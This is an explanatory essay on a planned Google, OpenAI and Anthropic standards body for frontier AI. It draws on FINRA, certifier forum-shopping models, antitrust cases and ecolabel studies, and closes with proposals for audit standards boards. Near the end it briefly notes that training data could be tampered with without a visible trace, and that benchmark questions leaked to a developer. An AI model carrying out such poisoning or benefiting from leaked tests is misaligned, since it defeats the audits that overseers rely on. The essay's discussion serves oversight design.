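Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed the body in July 2026. Developers would at first share new models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis expected most of its funding to come from industry, because it would need top researchers and a lot of computing power.

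The other two chief executives wanted different kinds of oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground a plane. OpenAI's Sam Altman preferred an international forum that would certify countries and companies.

That month the Trump administration was considering a regulator similar to Hassabis's idea, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It would have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea.

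On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other details come from unnamed people who spoke to the news site The Information. Its 24 September article, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027.

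The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, points out that nobody has said how it would enforce the standards. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's article, adds that the working group had not decided who could join or whether the body would test models itself. The group did not expect the first assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download.

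The group had also discussed possible leaders, though it had not approached all of them. They included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and two possible scientific advisers: Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both advisers know the subject well, but each would have to stay out of some decisions, because METR might need the body's certificate and OpenAI would have to follow its rules.

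### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, monitors the markets for manipulation and licenses people who sell securities, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Much of FINRA's power comes from federal law, so AI companies could not fully copy it on their own.

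| Feature of FINRA | What the law adds | What a voluntary AI body could do |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join | Invite companies, which could refuse or leave |
| Fines | A member that won't pay can lose its right to do business | Write fines into a contract, or hold a deposit |
| Expulsion | Shuts a broker out of most business with the public | Take away a certificate |
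| Supervision | The SEC approves most rules, can change them and hears appeals | Appoint independent directors, or publish its decisions |

Fines would lose the least force without a statute. If each member put a large sum in escrow when it joined, the body could keep some of it after a violation, and a company that expected to break the rules would have good reason not to sign. There's no sign that the three companies plan this. Expulsion would hurt only if customers, insurers or governments cared about the certificate. A contract can't recreate supervision by a public agency.

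Supervision matters because FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, failed to police its own members. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, such as 10⅛. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police the dealers, and the case led to a governing board with a majority from outside the industry.

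Christie and Schultz could discover the pattern because researchers had access to the quotes. An AI standards body could give outsiders similar data by publishing incident reports in a common format, but if it kept the reports confidential, only its members would learn from them.

FINRA wants to let industry representatives hold a majority of its board again, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). It needs the SEC's permission. A private AI body could make the same change whenever its own charter allowed.

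Legal power also brings constitutional limits. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body can't use government power unsupervised. In a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, asks whether an AI version of FINRA would survive such challenges. A purely voluntary body largely avoids the problem because it has no government power.

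### Choosing the most lenient believable certifier

Companies that can choose who judges them are tempted to choose a lenient judge. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole analysed this temptation in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006). In their model, a seller needs a certifier's approval to persuade buyers who can't see a product's quality. A lenient certifier approves more products, but buyers have less reason to believe it. The seller therefore picks the most lenient certifier that buyers still believe.

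Suppose AI models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and nobody knows a model's score until a certifier tests it. Buyers know each certifier's pass mark and will buy a certified model only if the models that certifier approves score at least 65 on average. A certifier with a pass mark of *t* approves (100 − *t*)% of models, and the approved models have an average score of (*t* + 100)/2.

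| Certifier | Pass mark | Share of models approved | Average score of approved models | Do buyers accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10 | 90% | 55 | No |
| Middling | 40 | 60% | 70 | Yes |
| Strict | 70 | 30% | 85 | Yes |

The developer chooses the middling certifier, which doubles its chance of approval compared with the strict one. About 42% of the models this certifier approves score between 40 and 65. Buyers would reject those models if they could see the scores, but the better models raise the average score of the approved models.

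Now suppose a developer has such a good reputation that buyers will accept an average of 55. It can use the lenient certifier. Lerner and Tirole show that sellers whose products already look attractive can use more lenient certifiers, while those with weaker products need tougher ones. So support from three of the most admired AI companies is not evidence that a standards body has high standards.

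Buyers in the example also know more than they probably would in practice. If they mistook the lenient certifier for the middling one, every developer would want to use the lenient one. That could easily happen under an accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

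The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would probably benefit from strict entry requirements, but the accord does leave this gap. The planned standards body could help fill it by refusing to certify weak auditors, although the companies may have hired auditors before the body opens.

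The body itself would still face forum shopping. If it set a pass mark of 70, a member could double its chance of approval by moving to a credible rival with a mark of 40. The founders might anticipate this and choose 40 from the start. A large supplier can leave a label and back another, as Alaska's salmon processors did, though many returned when European buyers kept asking for the original. Brokers have much less choice, because the law requires them to belong to FINRA.

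AI developers already have other forums. The Open Secure AI Alliance has more than 120 members and has proposed its own guidelines, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites companies, academics, officials and civil-society groups to write a standard together. A rival forum isn't necessarily less strict, and ANSI's process looks more open than the one the three companies have described. But each additional forum makes it harder for a hospital to know what any one certificate means.

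### Why build it anyway

The best argument for the body is that Congress has not created a better one. Hassabis wanted it running within months, and electricity companies founded INPO, the nuclear industry's inspectorate, in the year of the Three Mile Island accident. A weak start also need not be permanent. SFI, the timber industry's label, separated from its trade association, though that took thirteen years.

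Expertise is another reason. Frazier argues that existing government systems are not suited to finding the risks of advanced models or judging the developers' safeguards. Some members of the companies' working group reportedly think the federal centre that already tests models lacks the resources to keep up. People who have trained such models know where to look for problems, although they may have grown used to risks that would alarm an outsider.

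Common rules would also make it less risky for a company to delay a dangerous model. A company that delays alone may lose customers to a competitor, but it loses fewer if the competitor has to pass the same test. A joint body could also collect fees from every member and assign auditors at random, as the experiment in Gujarat did. A single company can't do this convincingly. No report says that the three companies intend to do it, and they would have to give up the power to choose who examines them.

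Critics doubt that companies will write rules that go against their own interests. ARI, an American advocacy group, says people who might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them" and wants the government to set mandatory standards. Steele (2026), in an essay for the Roosevelt Institute think tank, draws a similar lesson from financial regulation and would give self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role.

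Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already created the Frontier Model Forum to work on safety and common standards. According to 李, a person who had been involved in the Forum's work told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up another organisation. A new body created for that reason would lend the companies legitimacy without providing real assurance. The companies could answer this criticism if the body's charter gave it a power that the Forum lacks, such as the right to publish a member's failed test.

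### When a safety rule restrains trade

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with them, so Gomez has an interest in saying so, but competitors' safety rules can indeed keep rivals out. In the 1980s American makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a private fire-safety association's influential code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel makers were not immune from antitrust law. (The FSC's three chambers would have defeated this tactic, because new members don't increase a chamber's share of the vote.)

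American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions alone are not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Agreeing on how to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon is probably much safer legally, because each company still decides what to sell and when. Agreeing to delay releases because competition is dangerous seems riskier, because it resembles the argument the Court rejected.

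Under Hassabis's proposal, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if tests uncovered major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

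The subscribers may struggle to prove their case, because executives can say similar things in public without having agreed on anything. Minutes showing that a joint body had arranged a slowdown would be much stronger evidence. Courts have sometimes shielded brokers' rules from antitrust suits because the SEC supervised those rules, but the AI companies lost the prospect of similar protection when the federal plan stalled. Their lawyers may therefore steer the body towards testing methods and reporting forms and away from the power to hold back a model. Expelling a member could also be legally risky if customers came to treat the certificate as essential.

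### Private verifiers with a government licence

Fathom, an American non-profit, proposes that the government license independent private organisations to check AI developers. Officials would decide what outcomes they want, such as a low risk that a model helps with cyberattacks, and the licensed organisations would check whether developers achieve them. Developers would volunteer for the checks, and those that passed would get some legal protection if someone later sued them over harm. The government could withdraw an organisation's licence for poor work.

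In the worked example, a government that licensed only verifiers with a pass mark of at least 60 would rule out both the lenient and the middling one. Developers would still look for the most lenient licensed verifier, so verifiers competing for their business would probably set their pass marks near 60.

The legal protection could make this pressure worse. In Lerner and Tirole's model, sellers avoid a certifier that buyers don't believe. But a certificate that also protects a developer in court is valuable even when no customer trusts it, so the licence has to prevent lax certification, as buyers' scepticism did before. Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent. From 1975 American regulators let brokers hold less capital against bonds that recognised agencies rated highly. The companies that issued the bonds chose and paid the agencies, which gave top ratings to many mortgage securities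 that collapsed in the financial crisis of 2007–08.

In 2025, California considered a version of Fathom's idea in Senate Bill 813, which would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. The bill did not become law that year. The federal government has since chosen a looser approach. After the September accord, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick with self-regulation for the major developers.

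One existing law might still give private AI standards some force. On 1 December 2026 the Long-Term Stock Exchange announced that it had filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC. They would require an independent examination every year and public reports on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). An exchange is legally required to enforce its rules once the SEC approves them, a duty the three companies' planned body would not have. But a developer that dislikes the rules can list its shares on another exchange.

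## Whether lessons from product labels carry over to AI

A certificate from the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning will help careful developers only if somebody can tell it from a less demanding one, and the same is true of a safety board's charter. Studies of how well shoppers, professional buyers and journalists judge the governance of product labels suggest that most people don't look at it closely.

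### Who reads the rules

*Third-Party Certification, Sponsorship and Consumers' Ecolabel Use* (Darnall, Ji and Vázquez-Brust, 2016) analysed an online survey of 1,278 British consumers. Respondents said how much they trusted governments, environmental groups and private companies to give them credible information about climate change. They then looked at five labels and said how likely each was to influence what they bought.

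People who trusted governments and environmental groups more were more likely to say that labels from these sponsors would influence them, whether or not an outside firm had checked the products. The researchers expected outside checks to matter more to people who distrusted business. The last column shows how the odds of a label influencing someone changed with each extra point of trust in business on a five-point scale.

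| Label | Sponsor, as the researchers classed it | Outside certifier? | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy rating | Government | No | −19% |
| EU Eco Flower | Government | Yes | −19% |
| FSC | Environmental group | Yes | −15% |
| Soil Association organic | Business association | Yes | −19% |
| Mobius Loop (recycling) | Business association | No | −12%, not statistically significant |

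Darnall and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that outside certification can win over people who distrust a business sponsor. The evidence is thin, because it depends on one label of each kind, and the researchers did not test whether the two close figures, 19% and 12%, really differ. The EU energy rating has no outside certifier, yet its figure matches the organic label's, so people who distrust business may simply like labels. The two business labels are also odd examples, because the Soil Association is a registered charity and anyone can print the recycling loop without permission.

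The firmer result is that people judge a label by who is behind it. *The institutional design of ecolabels* (Darnall, Ji and Potoski, 2020) tested whether this shortcut works, using what managers of 189 labels reported about their own rules. Industry labels generally had the weakest rules. For example, 49% required independent audits, compared with 64% of labels from independent sponsors and 68% of government labels. Industry labels were under-represented in the sample, perhaps because managers with weak rules chose not to answer, so the true gap may be wider.

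Even so, with a gap of only 15 percentage points, a label's sponsor is an unreliable guide to whether it requires such audits. If a shopper picked one independent label and one industry label at random, only the independent one would require them about 33% of the time, and only the industry one about 18% of the time. In the other half of cases, both or neither would. Roughly a third of the labels of each kind also don't show their sponsor.

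Who funds a labelling body may be an even weaker guide to how rigorous it is. In *Correlates of rigorous and credible transnational governance*, van der Ven (2015) studied 123 labelling bodies and found little evidence that industry funding made them worse at following 38 recommended practices. Bodies that were non-profits or had an environmental group as a partner followed more of these practices. The practices are mostly procedural, such as publishing standards and managing conflicts of interest, so a body could follow them all and still write a weak standard.

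In *Governance of eco-labels*, Castka and Corbett asked 67 people who work with labels professionally, including retail buyers, officials and consumer advocates, to rate how well the labels were governed. In the final set of 41 labels, the FSC scored about 4 out of 5, while SFI, PEFC and a Canadian forestry scheme scored a little over 3. Castka and Corbett also had about 3,000 press articles coded as favourable, neutral or unfavourable, and compared the ratings and the press coverage with six governance practices.

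Experts rated labels higher when a government ran them or their auditors were accredited. Ratings were not clearly higher for labels with independent audits, site visits, tracking of products through the supply chain or open standard-setting. Castka and Corbett suspect that experts know how much these practices vary, since a site visit can be thorough or cursory. Only open standard-setting was associated with favourable press coverage, and the experts' ratings barely correlated with the tone of that coverage (0.09). The ratings measure reputation, though. The main analysis also left out the fifth of experts who disagreed most with the rest, which makes the experts look more consistent than they were.

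An outsider will therefore learn more by finding out how each of a safety board's eight features works in practice than by checking that the features exist. Few chatbot users will do that, but a hospital, an insurer or a government department could, and pressure from such buyers may matter more than pressure from individual users. In 2013 an executive at the retailer Marks and Spencer said that shoppers make their choices in 30 seconds and predicted that labels would increasingly be aimed at the supply chain.

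### Where a safety board differs from a label

Most labels cover many businesses, but most safety boards oversee one company. The MSC can suspend a small fishery and lose little income. A board that clashes with its only company may lose its funding, its access and its reason to exist. In this respect, the record of labels probably makes safety boards look stronger than they are. On the other hand, a board for one company doesn't have to keep its rules loose enough to attract members. The authority that the three AI companies are planning would have to, so it is more like the labels.

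Outsiders can also check a forest much more easily than an unreleased model. Researchers didn't need the FSC's permission to use satellite images, or the MSC's to use published estimates of fish stocks. Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale, but by then the company has already decided to release it. Before release, they depend on what the company shows them, and even METR had to publish its assessment of Anthropic with most of its best evidence redacted. Governance therefore matters more for AI, because outsiders have so little else to go on, but it is also harder to find out which governance features work.

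Labels mostly judge routine practice, where an average improvement is worth having. A safety board may exist mainly to prevent something rare and severe, for which averages are little use. As an invented example, suppose a company has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and an effective board would cut that to 1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 90% likely with an effective board and 82% likely without one. After ten such years, an outsider who initially thought the board was 30% likely to be effective would raise that estimate only to 32%. In Chile, ten years of land-use data were enough to detect an effect. For AI, outsiders need records of more frequent events, such as near misses, requests for more testing and delayed releases.

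AI standards are also less settled. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) note in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that in less than a year ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then gained the ability to read and generate images. A forest certificate lasts five years, but a chatbot could change so much within months that its certificate no longer describes it. This favours letting a board use its judgement instead of a fixed rulebook, but outsiders can check compliance with a rulebook more easily than they can check judgement.

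Finally, a shopper who distrusts a label can buy another brand, but a hospital that switches AI suppliers can still be attacked by a hacker using the model it rejected. Customer pressure therefore can't do as much for AI as it did for Chilean timber, and a court or regulator has to do more. The difference is one of degree, since people who live near a river can't opt out of pollution either. That makes the heavy industry cases better guides than the labels on this point.

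Because of these differences, we can't use the size of the FSC's effect in Chile to estimate how much a safety board reduces the risk from AI. But lessons about incentives, such as the one from Gujarat's pollution auditors, should carry over fairly well, because auditors face the same temptation in any industry when the companies they audit pick and pay them.

### Scoring the companies instead

Outsiders who can't see how a safety board works can try to grade the company it oversees. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models for dangers and reporting the models' limitations. Sixteen companies had signed by July 2024, but the White House set up no way to monitor whether they kept the commitments.

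Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024 (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). The average score was 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

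A zero could mean poor security, or good security that the company preferred not to describe. The companies had not promised to publish anything except under the commitment on public reporting. Wang and colleagues also left out leaks and press reports, so companies largely controlled their own scores. For example, Microsoft's early release of GPT-4 in India could have lowered its score or OpenAI's only if one of them had published it. For future commitments, the researchers recommend that each company report within about six months on what it did and whether it changed anything as a result.

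The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index relied more on expert judgement, with reviewers grading companies on 37 indicators. According to Axios, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The three that failed were among four companies that had not answered the institute's survey, which may partly explain their grades. The institute also campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safeguards.

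The index is more useful for comparison over time. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models approached specified danger thresholds. An outsider can ask a safety board whether it agreed to the change, objected, or heard about it afterwards.

The grades don't settle that question because they describe the whole company. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but its Oversight Board is very unlikely to be the reason, since it deals with posts. Anthropic may rank first as much because of how much it publishes as because of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. A poor grade is a little more informative. If a company with a supposedly powerful safety board keeps missing its own published commitments, the board is either failing to notice or failing to make the company comply.

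### Voting rules, contracts and time

Some of the details that decide whether a board can act look like formalities. Suppose five members vote on each release. Each has a 70% chance of objecting to a dangerous model and a 20% chance of objecting needlessly to a safe one, and they judge independently. (These figures are invented too.)

| Objections needed to stop a release | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
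|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 26% |
| 3 | 84% | 6% |
| 4 | 53% | Under 1% |

A company could truthfully say under any of these rules that its board can stop a release. Two objections are enough if release needs four votes in favour, but nearly half the dangerous models get through if stopping a release needs four votes against. Real boards would do worse than the table suggests, because members who have all seen the same company presentation will tend to miss the same things. Outsiders should also ask what happens when too few members turn up. If the release then goes ahead, the company can get a model released by calling a meeting at short notice.

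A safety board's rights are usually easier to enforce if they are in the company's charter, or attached to a special class of shares like the one Anthropic's trust holds, than if they are in a contract. If the company breaks a contract with the board, a court may award money instead of ordering the company to comply, which does little to help a board that wanted a model held back.

Board members also need enough time to do the reviews. Axon's old ethics board had two official meetings a year, and members received $5,000 annually plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. That may be enough for advice on whether police cameras should recognise faces, but it isn't enough for reviewing a series of AI models, each with its own test results. Experts who could do that work full time are scarce and usually have other jobs.

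### A board to keep audit standards current

Manheim and colleagues propose a different kind of body, an audit standards board, which would maintain the rules for auditing AI systems. They want it to be permanent because they expect any fixed standard to be out of date within a year. New abilities can appear as models grow, and people find uses that the original tests did not cover. In 2023, for example, developers built AutoGPT by linking several copies of a language model so that it could pursue multi-step plans, which earlier audits had not considered. Fixed tests can also leak, as when OpenAI had undisclosed access to many of the questions and answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI.

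They also want auditors to examine how a company builds a model, as drug regulators examine how medicines are made, because problems may not be visible in the finished model. For example, someone could tamper with the training data without leaving a visible trace. Auditors could also ask developers to predict a model's abilities before training and compare the predictions with the results. If a model turned out far more capable than expected, that would be a warning that its developers did not understand it well, even if it passed every test.

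Manheim and colleagues think standards the industry writes for itself lack credibility, so the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan would probably not satisfy them without outside control. They acknowledge that independent bodies can fall under industry influence too, and cite drug regulation as a warning.

A body that can revise its standards as technology changes can also relax them when a company complains. That flexibility conflicts with the case for fixing rules in advance, but the body could reduce the conflict by treating the limit and the test separately. For example, the limit on how much help a model may give someone trying to build a biological weapon might stay the same for years, while the tests for measuring that help change every few months. The body could adopt a stricter test immediately but give the public a few weeks' notice, with reasons, before adopting an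 easier one.
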